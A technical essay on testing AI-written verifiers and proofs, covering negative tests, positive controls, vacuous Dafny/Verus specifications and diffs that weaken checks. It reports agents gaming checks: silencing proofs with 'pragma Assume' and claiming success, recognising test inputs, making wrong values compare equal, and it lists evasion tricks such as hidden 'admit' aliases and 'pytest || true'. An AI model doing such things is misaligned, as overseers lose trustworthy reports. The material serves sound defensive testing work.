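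Negative tests can't distinguish a working check from one that refuses everything, so the tests need valid inputs too. Let *a* be the share of valid inputs the check accepts, and *b* the share of invalid inputs it accepts. A perfect check has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *a* − *b* = 1. If the verdict doesn't depend on whether the input is valid, *a* = *b* and the difference is 0.

The table shows the rates for several payroll verifiers, using one valid token and four bad ones with a single defect each:

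| Verifier | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `return True` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `return False` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No signature comparison | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Only decodes the token | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

*VerifierBench* scores an AI-written verifier by adding the percentage of valid solutions it accepts to the percentage of invalid ones it refuses, then subtracting 100. If the verifier always reaches a verdict, its score is 100(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the fractions of valid and invalid solutions it accepts. A verifier that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0. A crash earns no credit on either kind of input, so a verifier that always crashes scores −100.

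The difference works well for detecting constant verdicts but is a poor measure of security. The verifier without a signature comparison scores 3/4, although anyone can forge a token it will accept. The score also depends on which invalid inputs are chosen. If all four bad tokens were random letters, the verifier that only decodes would refuse them all and get a perfect score. For a login check, reporting *b* separately for each kind of bad token is safer.

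### One defect per token

The simplest way to get a suitable set of bad tokens is to start with a valid one and change one property at a time:

```python
good = {"sub": "clerk", "aud": "payroll", "exp": NOW + 3600}
no_expiry = {"sub": "clerk", "aud": "payroll"}

bad_tokens = {
    "malformed": sign(no_expiry, TEST_KEY),
    "wrong signature": sign(good, FORGER_KEY),
    "expired": sign({**good, "exp": NOW - 1}, TEST_KEY),
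    "wrong audience": sign({**good, "aud": "holidays"}, TEST_KEY),
}

def test_each_refusal():
    token = sign(good, TEST_KEY)
    assert verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is True
    for defect, token in bad_tokens.items():
        assert verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is False, defect
```

`TEST_KEY` is a private key made for the tests, and `PUBLIC_KEY` is its public half. The notation `{**good, "exp": NOW - 1}` copies the good claims and replaces the expiry time. Each bad token corresponds to one refusal site, and if the verifier accepts one, the error message identifies the defect. A few impressive forgeries can't replace a systematic list like this. Hill's 16 tampered bundles caught only 10 of 112 deletions.

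Suppose the forged token has also expired. A verifier that never compares signatures will still refuse it because of the expiry date, so the test passes and the missing comparison goes undetected.

*Combinatorial Robustness Testing based on Error-Constraints* (Fögen, 2021) calls this the "invalid input masking effect". Combinatorial testing, which tries many combinations of input values in relatively few tests, becomes less effective when some of the values are invalid. The remedy is to test valid and invalid values separately. *4.2.1 Equivalence Partitioning*, an online guide to choosing test inputs, also advises testing each group of invalid values individually.

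A test input can also acquire a second defect as it ages. Programmers often save a forged token in a file and check it against the real clock. At first, the invalid signature is the token's only defect. Once the token expires, the check would refuse it even without the signature comparison, and the test report doesn't change. The payroll test avoids this because it sets `NOW` itself.

Sometimes one change inevitably breaks two rules. When *VerifierBench* used mutation testing to check its test inputs, another check refused the input anyway in some cases. The paper disabled that check in both the original and the damaged verifier, then compared the two again. It lists these results separately because they hold only while the other check is off.

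### What a run of refusals proves

If a verifier refuses 100 randomly chosen forged tokens, *b* is probably small for such tokens, but it needn't be zero. When the true rate is *b*, the chance that all of *n* independent tokens are refused is (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *b* gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

*b*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

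If the true rate were above this limit, the check would refuse all *n* inputs less than 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Random invalid inputs, all refused | Exact limit on *b* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

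The rule is familiar in medicine, where a small trial may end without any patient having a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). Carter and Woolson derive the exact formula and warn against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 2004). They also use the formula to work out how large a study needs to be. By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that *b* is below 1% takes 299 refusals in a row.

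The limit applies only to the kind of input sampled. Testing three thousand tokens signed with random wrong keys puts *b* below about 0.1% for such tokens, but provides no information about tokens with an empty signature, which one of the earlier faulty verifiers accepted every time. The rule doesn't apply to the four hand-picked tokens in the payroll test because they aren't a random sample. They are useful because each one reaches a different refusal.

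Even a valid limit on how often a verifier accepts forged tokens can be too weak for a login. If a verifier accepted one forged token in 1,000, an attacker who sent 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of getting in. An attacker who knew which forged tokens it accepts could send one of those instead.

### Where invalid inputs come from

Altering valid inputs is usually the best way to start, because the results resemble real input closely enough to avoid early refusal. *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (2018) describes a method that changes a valid input until it becomes invalid and keeps a test case from each side of the boundary. For the payroll verifier, one such pair is a token that expires exactly at `NOW`, which it must refuse, and one that expires a second later, which it must accept.

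*VerifierBench* contains 3,427 invalid solutions, most made by altering a correct one. Of the 3,427, 999 lack something required, such as an argument or an action. Another 907 have one important value wrong, and 501 add a failure or side effect. A further 796 are attacks that exploit gaps in the checking, forge signs of success, or interfere with the verifier.

Coding agents can do some of this work if they are told to. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes an instruction for agents to try empty, missing and boundary values, malformed or very large inputs, odd characters and repeated calls, and to decide what the correct response to each should be. An agent following this instruction would probably try a token with an empty signature. It might not try a well-formed token signed with the wrong key, because the list mostly covers unusual-looking data and that token would look normal.

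Old bug reports are another source of inputs that a check must refuse. In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written harnesses, the software that runs a coding agent's tools and enforces its permissions. They collected 21,083 reports about four existing harnesses, assuming that models would repeat many of the mistakes people had made, then read the most relevant ones and turned them into tests. When a test exposed a fault, they varied that test one element at a time. For example, a test with a link to a forbidden file could lead to tests with a link to a folder or a link to another link.

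Property-based testing generates the inputs automatically from a general rule. This example uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(text())
def test_changed_name(name):
    assume(name != "clerk")
    token = replace_claim(VALID_TOKEN, "sub", name)
    assert verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") is False
```

Hypothesis runs the test with 100 different names by default. `replace_claim` changes the name but keeps the old signature, so every generated token is a forgery and the test needs no list of expected answers. The `assume` line discards the one name that would leave the token valid.

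Random changes to a token don't always make it invalid. A signature made with the ES256 algorithm has 512 bits, which a token stores as 86 characters of six bits each. That leaves four spare bits in the last character, and many decoders ignore them. A test that replaces the last character may therefore send a valid signature and fail even though the verifier was right to accept it.

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs. A fuzzer normally looks for crashes, and a check that just runs `return True` never crashes, so the fuzzer needs an extra rule that counts accepting a forged token as a failure. Purely random bytes also test the later comparisons poorly, because nearly all such inputs fail to decode.

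When the right answer is unclear, a developer can compare the check's results with those of an independent implementation. They might send the same tokens to `verify_token` and to an established token library, then investigate each token for which the results differ. The gutted verifier's result would differ from the library's on every bad token. Ge and colleagues used a related method to find test ideas, comparing the source code of an AI-written harness with that of a mature one. They kept only the differences they could trace to a requirement, since two correct programs can differ in harmless ways.

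Comparing two results is useful only to the extent that they are independent. Hill mentions a test that compared two runs of a program in the same runtime, the software that executes the program. The test kept passing while different runtimes produced 69 differences. Two verifiers written by the same model could also agree because they both miss the same errors.

### Proving that the test could have failed

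A test that expects a refusal can also pass for the wrong reason. For example, a test might request the payroll page with a forged token and assert that no salary appears in the response. It passes if the verifier works, but also if the page is broken and never shows salaries. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue in medicine, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a trial reports none. ISTQB's *CTAL TA Syllabus v3.1.2* (2024), a training standard for software testers, similarly requires a test environment in which defects can show up.

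A positive control is a companion case that proves the test could have observed the effect it looks for. Ge and colleagues explain their controls with the example of a harness whose file-reading tool must not read outside the project folder. The test puts a link in the folder to a file outside it. A scripted stand-in for the model asks the tool to read the link, and the test passes if the file's content is absent from the harness's next request to the model.

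They identify three ways for this to pass vacuously, assuming the assertion itself is correct. The last column applies their idea to the payroll page:

| Cause | Control for the file-reading test | Control for the payroll page |
|---|---|---|
| Channel: the content would never appear where the test looks | Read an ordinary file and confirm that its content reaches the model | Send a valid token and confirm that salaries appear |
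| Same form: the attempt would fail even without the rule | Open the same link with the command-line tool, which the rule doesn't cover, and confirm that the file is readable | Send the same forged token to a public page and confirm that the page loads |
| Reverse: the program refuses everything of this kind | Read a link that stays inside the folder and confirm that its content reaches the model | Send a genuine token that uses the same algorithm and confirm that the service accepts it |

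One control may cover two causes. If the harness can read a link inside the folder and pass on its content, the channel works, so the file-reading test needs no separate channel control.

Of the 328 test cases in the benchmark, 130 have at least one control. The rest often don't need one, because a test that requires something to appear fails when nothing happens. Controls are useful for tests that require something to be absent, since those pass when nothing happens.

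If a control fails, Ge and colleagues count the test as failed too. That is sensible in a benchmark, where a model shouldn't earn points for a tool that doesn't work, but it can also fail a check that works. For example, a harness with a broken command-line tool fails the file-reading test even if its file-reading tool correctly blocks the link. In an ordinary project, "not tested" would be a more accurate result, as long as it also stops the release.

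Nineteen models each built three harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses did best, passing 53% of the tests on average, and the weakest model's passed 27%. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra on ordinary scenarios, 81% to 72%, but did worse on boundary cases, 37% to 49%, so a benchmark of only ordinary scenarios would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

### Verifiers that refuse valid work

Models asked to write a verifier often make the opposite mistake from a hollow check. In *VerifierBench*, a model receives a task that an agent might be given, such as cancelling a booking or repairing a program, and writes a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions to judge, which the model doesn't see while it writes. The table shows five of the 19 models tested with the same agent software:

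| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 were better at refusing invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Much of that apparent strictness is worthless, because a verifier that refuses everything also refuses 100% of invalid solutions, just as `return False` does. In detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the wrongly refused solutions came from verifiers that refused everything they were given for a task. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks on one group of tasks, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions there.

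One task was to submit a credit card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra's verifier refused all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless lookup that was missing from its list of permitted operations. The model's own test solution didn't include the lookup, but still failed because the model had used up its allowed trial runs. The model wrote that it had not finished testing with valid solutions, but submitted the verifier anyway. For eight of the 16 over-strict verifiers that the researchers examined closely, no valid solution had passed the model's own tests.

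More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. On one group of tasks, a higher setting made GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accept 63 more valid solutions, but they also accepted 128 more invalid ones and corrected only three such errors. The acceptance rate for valid solutions or for invalid ones would be misleading on its own.

These results are consistent with the evidence that agents write checks that always pass. An agent that builds a payroll page usually has a test with a valid token, and a verifier that refuses everything would fail it. The benchmark's models had no such test unless they wrote it themselves. Whether a verifier accepts everything or refuses everything probably depends on which mistake its author gets to see. The scores come from a single verifier per model and task, so small differences between models mean little.

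Some older, established graders passed work they had not actually checked. Before the experiment, the researchers examined the graders that came with 267 existing tasks and excluded 45 tasks because of defects. In 35 of them, the grader counted skipped tests as passed. In another, the grader recorded a successful security check when the browser failed to start, because no warning had appeared on the screen. Three more graders misread test results, including one that gave full credit for an empty report.

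To prevent similar gaps, they required their own test inputs for each task to expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that refuses everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. The last is easy to forget, but a project with a single valid token can't detect a verifier that accepts only that token.

The payroll verifier is too strict in one respect. The token standard allows the audience to be a list, so a token could be valid for both "payroll" and "holidays". The verifier would refuse that token because it compares the whole list with the string "payroll". This does no harm while the login server issues tokens for one service at a time, but the tests would have revealed the problem if they had included a second valid token with a list as its audience.

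### Inputs nobody thought to try

Negative tests can only expose what somebody, or some generator, sends. Consider a line that a developer added while debugging:

```python
    if claims.get("sub") == "test-7f3a91":
        return True
```

If this line comes before the signature comparison, anyone who knows the name can get in. The check still rejects all four bad tokens, and trying random names would take too long to find the right one. Anyone who reads the source will see the line immediately. Some fuzzers can also find it, because they observe which values the program compares with its input and try those.

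The same problem arises with less suspicious code. A forged token exposes the verifier that takes its key from the token's header only if that header includes the forger's public key. The "wrong signature" token in `bad_tokens` has no such key, so the verifier uses the service's own key and correctly refuses it. Somebody has to think of that attack, or know it from another project, to add it to the list.

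An agent that can read a fixed list could also write a verifier that refuses exactly the four listed tokens and accepts everything else. Some of the agents that faced impossible tests did something similar when they recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. Generating new keys and claims for each run makes this much harder, as does hiding some of the bad tokens from the agent.

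A negative test needs an input known to be invalid. If the tester doesn't know whether company policy lets a manager open an employee's payslip, they can't tell whether the service is right to allow or refuse that request.

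## Machine-checked proofs that establish nothing

Unlike negative tests, formal verification can cover every input. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input. But the proof covers only what the specification states, and a specification can require nothing of the program, just as a test without assertions checks nothing.

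### Proving that a function returns the largest number

Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier. This Dafny function returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  for i := 1 to |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= m
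  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must satisfy. Here, the list must not be empty. Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true when the function returns. The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger, so only one answer satisfies both conditions.

The `invariant` lines help with the proof. Dafny checks that they hold before the loop starts and that each round preserves them, so they still hold when the loop ends. It turns each check into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for a counterexample. If the solver proves there are none, Dafny accepts the function. If someone changes `nums[i] > m` to `nums[i] < m`, Dafny rejects the function without running it.

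Language models can now do much of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. For 82% of the Dafny tasks, at least one model succeeded.

### Three ways to empty the proof

The simplest way is to leave out the postconditions:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
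{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this function. It has proved that the function finishes without crashing, but nothing about the result.

A postcondition can also be too weak. With `ensures m >= 0`, Dafny accepts the body `m := 0`, which returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. A less obvious mistake is to require only that no number in the list is larger than the result. A function that adds up the absolute values of the numbers satisfies that condition and returns 15 for the same list.

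The remaining way keeps both original postconditions but assumes what the proof should establish:

```dafny
  m := 0;
  assume m in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m;
```

An `assume` statement makes Dafny treat a claim as true without proof. The statement `assume false` lets any postcondition pass, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

The payroll verifier can have a weak specification that looks reasonable:

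```dafny
method VerifyToken(token: Token, key: Key, now: int, audience: string)
  returns (ok: bool)
  ensures Genuine(token, key, now, audience) ==> ok
{
  ok := true;
}
```

Suppose the predicate `Genuine`, which returns true or false, correctly describes a well-formed, signed, unexpired token for the right audience. Because `==>` means "implies", the postcondition requires the function to accept every genuine token, and a function that accepts everything meets that requirement. The proof establishes for all valid tokens what `test_valid_token` checks for one. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "exactly when", also requires the function to refuse every other token, so Dafny rejects a body that accepts everything.

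### Vacuity detection in hardware design

Hardware engineers ran into empty proofs in the 1990s, when they began to use model checkers. A model checker examines every state a design can reach and reports whether a given property always holds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A design that never produces a request satisfies this property, even if its acknowledgment circuit doesn't work.

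Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from IBM's own practice, and it describes runs made before engineers had corrected anything.

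The IBM work also led to a way of detecting vacuous passes. A property is vacuous in one of its parts if the property stays true whatever replaces that part. In the notation of temporal logic, the example is

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "eventually, whatever happens". To test whether the acknowledgment matters, an engineer replaces AF ack with the least favourable formula, "false":

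AG(req ⇒ false)

This version is true only if no request ever occurs. If it also passes the model checker, the original passed vacuously. The method resembles mutation testing, except that the engineer changes the specification instead of the program. One replacement is enough when the part occurs once in the property. For parts that occur several times, researchers have proposed competing definitions of vacuity, including one in a paper by Gurfinkel and Chechik.

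A Dafny programmer can try something similar by temporarily adding `ensures false`. A function that can return a result can't satisfy that condition, so if Dafny accepts the function, its preconditions or assumptions contradict each other. This exposes `assume false`, but not the longer assumption in `Largest`, which isn't a contradiction because it is true for some lists, such as [0].

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, but they know of no equivalent for the commands and test suites used to decide whether a coding agent has finished its work.

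### How much "verified" programs had proved

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written proofs establish. They reproduced a published system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a translator turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three sets of programming exercises. The researchers graded the results at three levels:

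1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

They call the test for level 3 the ensures-binding gate. Let *E*<sub>1</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*n*</sub> be a function's postconditions, Ids(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>) the names that occur in *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, and Preds(*S*) the predicates and functions that the specification *S* defines. The gate accepts the function if and only if

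*n* ≥ 1 ∧ ∃*i*, ∃*p* ∈ Preds(*S*) : *p* ∈ Ids(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The formula requires at least one postcondition (*n* ≥ 1) and requires that some postcondition contain a name from the specification. If it required every postcondition to contain such a name, the condition *n* ≥ 1 would be essential. Without it, a function with no postconditions would pass, just as Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list.

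| Exercises | Programs attempted | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The percentages for levels 2 and 3 are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted. On HumanEval, a report that gave only the verifier's verdict would show 99.1%, although nearly 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

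The most likely cause is the original system's prompt, which gives the model an example function without postconditions, followed by test cases in `expect` statements. The program checks these statements when it runs, but Dafny assumes they are true during verification. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the metric rather than the system, which was never designed to prove more. They tested only one model and didn't vary the prompt, so the figures don't show how other systems would perform.

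A specification can fail the gate without being empty, as Vempaty and colleagues emphasise. The full version of `Largest` would fail because it states its postconditions directly instead of naming a predicate, even though those postconditions completely determine the answer. An empty specification can also pass, for example if its postcondition names a predicate defined as `true`. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. The level 2 figure is firmer evidence of emptiness, since verifying a function with no postcondition proves nothing about its result.

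A program with an empty proof may still be correct. In the same experiment, 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. The 86 programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one, 80% against 94%, but the sample is small and they may have been attempts at harder problems. For most of these programs, the evidence that they worked came from the tests, and verification added very little.

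Passing the gate is no guarantee of correctness. Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the gate. They used it to write programs in Rust and selected those in which every component had a verified proof:

| Exercises | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

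Possible reasons include a specification that omits part of the requirement, a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust, and a mistake in the tests. The study doesn't separate them.

### Running the postcondition on wrong answers

To find out whether a postcondition is too weak, somebody can give it answers that it must reject. *Verified but Vacuous* uses a tool called Post2Exe for this, which comes from the VeriContest benchmark. It translates a postcondition into ordinary code and runs it on correct and incorrect answers. In Python, the condition that no number in the list is larger than the result would look like this:

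```python
def postcondition(nums, m):
    return all(x <= m for x in nums)

assert postcondition([5, 3, 7], 7)
assert not postcondition([5, 3, 7], 3)
assert not postcondition([5, 3, 7], 8)     # fails
```

The postcondition correctly accepts 7 and rejects 3, but it also wrongly accepts 8. A test set would miss this fault if all its wrong answers were too small.

Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) also passed a full evaluation that included Post2Exe and a check of the preconditions. The other programs passed the tests, but their specifications didn't match the task. If an agent later rewrote one of these programs, the same specification might accept a broken version.

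Weak specifications also affect published success rates. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Models sometimes gave trivial solutions to weak specifications. The researchers considered this correct behaviour because the solutions met the specifications.

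### Rejecting new escape markers

Neither the gate nor Post2Exe detects the assumption in `Largest`. Both would accept `Largest` if its postconditions named a good predicate. The fault is in the proof, so a detector has to look for statements that let the verifier accept a claim without proving it.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) does this for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus has several such escape markers. `assume` adds a fact without proof, `admit` accepts whatever remains to be proved, and `axiom` accepts a whole lemma. `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's postconditions without checking its body. These markers have legitimate uses, such as stating how hardware behaves, so banning them all would reject projects that use them properly.

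The researchers instead reject only markers that the agent added. A plain text search for `admit()` would be easy to evade. One of their examples imports `admit` under the name `shh`, and another hides `assume(false)` in a macro, a piece of code that generates other code. A separate tool compares the structure of the agent's version with the original and rejects any change to the original functions, preconditions or postconditions, so an agent can add lemmas but can't replace the theorem with an easier one.

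Bursuc and colleagues prevent some of the same tricks by having the model fill in marked gaps in a file. Their script searches the new text for bypasses such as `assume(false)` and `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof in the language Lean. It also prevents the model from changing a postcondition to `ensures true`. They anticipated that a model might comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model tried this.

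The table compares the three detectors on versions of `Largest`:

| Version | Gate | Postcondition run on wrong answers | Search for new markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `ensures m >= 0` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Named predicate that requires only `m >= 0` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Full specification in a named predicate, proof by assumption | accepts | accepts | rejects |
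| Full specification without a named predicate, honest proof | rejects | accepts | accepts |

In the table, a missing postcondition counts as one that accepts every answer. Only the gate raises a false alarm, in the last row. It is also the fastest way to look for missing specifications, taking less than 10 milliseconds per component. It would be sensible to use the gate only in projects that keep specifications in separate files, and to run the other two everywhere.

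### A protocol that could not elect a leader

All three detectors can miss a fault in the description of the system itself. Strelbytska and colleagues translated descriptions of distributed systems, taken from public repositories, into Verus and asked agents to prove properties of them. One described a protocol for electing a leader among a group of computers, and the property to be proved, called Agreement, was that no two computers are leaders in the same term.

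An agent claimed that Agreement was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A reviewer agent retraced it and found that even the first step was impossible. The description required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so a group of three or more computers could never leave its initial state.

The first agent then proved Agreement. In any group of two or more computers, no computer can become a candidate, so none can become a leader, and two leaders are impossible. The proof was valid, used no escape markers and left the theorem unchanged, but it was vacuous in the way that worried IBM's hardware engineers.

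A positive control would have caught the problem. The original description included one, the property EventualLeader, which requires that some computer eventually becomes leader. In groups of three or more computers, every possible run of the protocol violates this property.

An easier precaution is to submit an empty proof. Strelbytska and colleagues discarded a translated property if Verus accepted it with no proof steps. This test removed 145 of 6,070 translations made by a conventional program and 1,235 of 13,608 made by agents. Some of these properties may simply have been easy for the solver to prove, and the test would not have caught Agreement, which needed a real proof.

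### Proof as the judge of security software

Despite these problems, the case for formally verifying agent-written code is strong. A proof covers inputs nobody thought to test, and its validity doesn't depend on who wrote the code. A reviewer can read the specification instead of the implementation, which may be much longer. The agent also gets precise feedback when a proof fails.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports results from secunet, a German security company, where coding agents wrote encryption software and a messaging client and implemented several network protocols. They used SPARK, a subset of the Ada language that the tool GNATprove can verify. A human supervisor directed the agents but wrote no code or proofs for them. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, the individual statements that a verifier has to establish. About 5,000 of these belong to a data structure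 that a person had written.

FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer's similar implementation took about six weeks. Philipp estimates that verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as much effort as supervision, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

The total number of obligations is a poor measure of what the proofs cover. GNATprove established that the code computes the intended function for several older building blocks, including the AES cipher. For all the quantum-resistant schemes and network protocols, it established only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. That is valuable because attackers often exploit such errors, but code without them can still be wrong. For example, a token verifier that consists of `return True` has no run-time errors, yet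 it accepts every token.

The SSH software, which provides encrypted remote logins, had a fault outside its proof. The standard derives each encryption key from four values in a fixed order:

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *session_id*)

Here ‖ joins values together. The agent swapped *H* and *X* when deriving the keys. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the opening exchange between the two computers succeeded because it didn't use the derived keys. The fault appeared only when the software exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an established implementation. Two copies of the agent's software would have communicated without error because both would have made the same swap.

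The FrodoKEM code had a similar fault. It always stored two bits of the message in each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code matched the published test values for that version, and only the values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

While working on ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, an agent also silenced failing proofs with an escape marker, `pragma Assume`, SPARK's equivalent of `assume`, and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then began to exclude code from verification with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Some code, such as network connections, needs that setting, so he relied on instructions and review instead of an automatic ban. Rejecting only new, unapproved markers, as *TLA-Verus* does, would probably work better here.

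These results support a narrower role for the prover than the paper's title suggests. It can check whether code meets a specification, but here agents wrote most of the specifications too. Published standards, test values and independent software such as OpenSSH gave the project other ways to find mistakes. A company's own permission rules usually have none of these, so a person has to decide whether the specification is right.

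### When the verifier itself is wrong

The verifier is also software and can have faults. Verus relies on the solver z3, and if z3 wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts a false proof. A later project by Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), reports faults in five solvers, including z3, that could produce wrong results of this kind or valid proofs of the wrong problem. It also reports faults in three programs that check solvers' proofs.

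To fix this, he makes the solver write its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program checks. Agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct with separate tools. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. The project also lists every remaining escape marker with a justification, and a tool reports any difference between the list and the code.

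In a deliberately damaged version of a verified checker, somebody had swapped the calls that report acceptance and rejection. Verus still accepted the program, which printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The specification covered the checker's decision but not the message users saw. In the repaired version, Verus allows the call that prints "verified" only where the program has established that the proof is sound.

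The project freezes a specification after review and blocks ordinary attempts to edit it, to stop agents from weakening it. Philipp acknowledges that somebody can also freeze a wrong specification. If the payroll project froze `VerifyToken` with `==>` where it needed `<==>`, no agent could weaken the postcondition, but `ok := true` would still satisfy it.

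## Comparing versions to catch a check being weakened

Most projects have no formal specification to freeze, but they can use the previous version of the code as the reference instead. If the payroll verifier rejected tokens for the holiday calendar yesterday and accepts them today, somebody should be able to explain why. The comparison reveals only changes, so it misses a verifier that was already `return True` yesterday and hasn't changed.

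Someone who reads only the current files can miss a weakened check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which a model has to confirm that tests pass before a company opens a coding challenge to 40,000 students. The test file required two different answers for one input, so the tests always failed. Only a curriculum board may change that file, but a senior engineer then edited it in a commit announced as a fix to the worked answers that students see. The model read the code and the test file, ran the tests and reported a pass without opening the commit log, which showed the edit.

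### Signals in a change

A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. A program can search it, or compare the two versions directly, for signs that a check has become weaker:

| Signal | How to compute it | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer assertions or refusal sites | Parse both versions, match functions by name and compare the counts | Four refusals become three |
| New skip marker | Search the added lines for the test framework's markers | `@pytest.mark.skip` above the forged-token test |
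| Wider tolerance | Pair the comparisons and compare their numbers | `now >= exp` becomes `now >= exp + 86400`, a day later |
| Expected value replaced by current output | Pair the assertions and look for the same input with a new expected value | `is False` becomes `is True` for a forged token |
| New catch-all error handler | Search the syntax tree for new handlers that catch every error and don't refuse | `except Exception: pass` |
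| Verification switched off | Compare the settings that production loads | `VERIFY_TOKENS` changes from true to false |
| Build step ignores failure | Search the build files for added instructions to continue | `pytest` becomes `pytest \|\| true` |

Pairing assertions is the hardest of these, because a change may rename or reorder them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a language model to find corresponding assertions in the two versions and copy out only those that require different outcomes. If an assertion exists in only one version, the model must mark it as absent from the other instead of pairing it with a different assertion. If the test passes, the new expected value will always match the program's current output, so a match doesn't justify the edit. A reviewer has to check whether the requirement changed.

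Settings are also easy to miss, because their effect may appear only when the program runs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents extend their own code over 5 to 15 steps. One task was to modernise a website, and its grader looked for warnings about outdated code. In a trial attack, turning off the warnings in the configuration was enough to pass that part of the grading. The grader now captures the warnings inside the running program, where the configuration can't silence them. The equivalent for the payroll service is to send a forged token to the deployed version.

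*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, adds two patterns to the list. One is code that makes wrong values compare as equal, like GPT-5's class in the Django task. The other is code that detects whether a test is running, for example by looking for a variable that the test framework sets.

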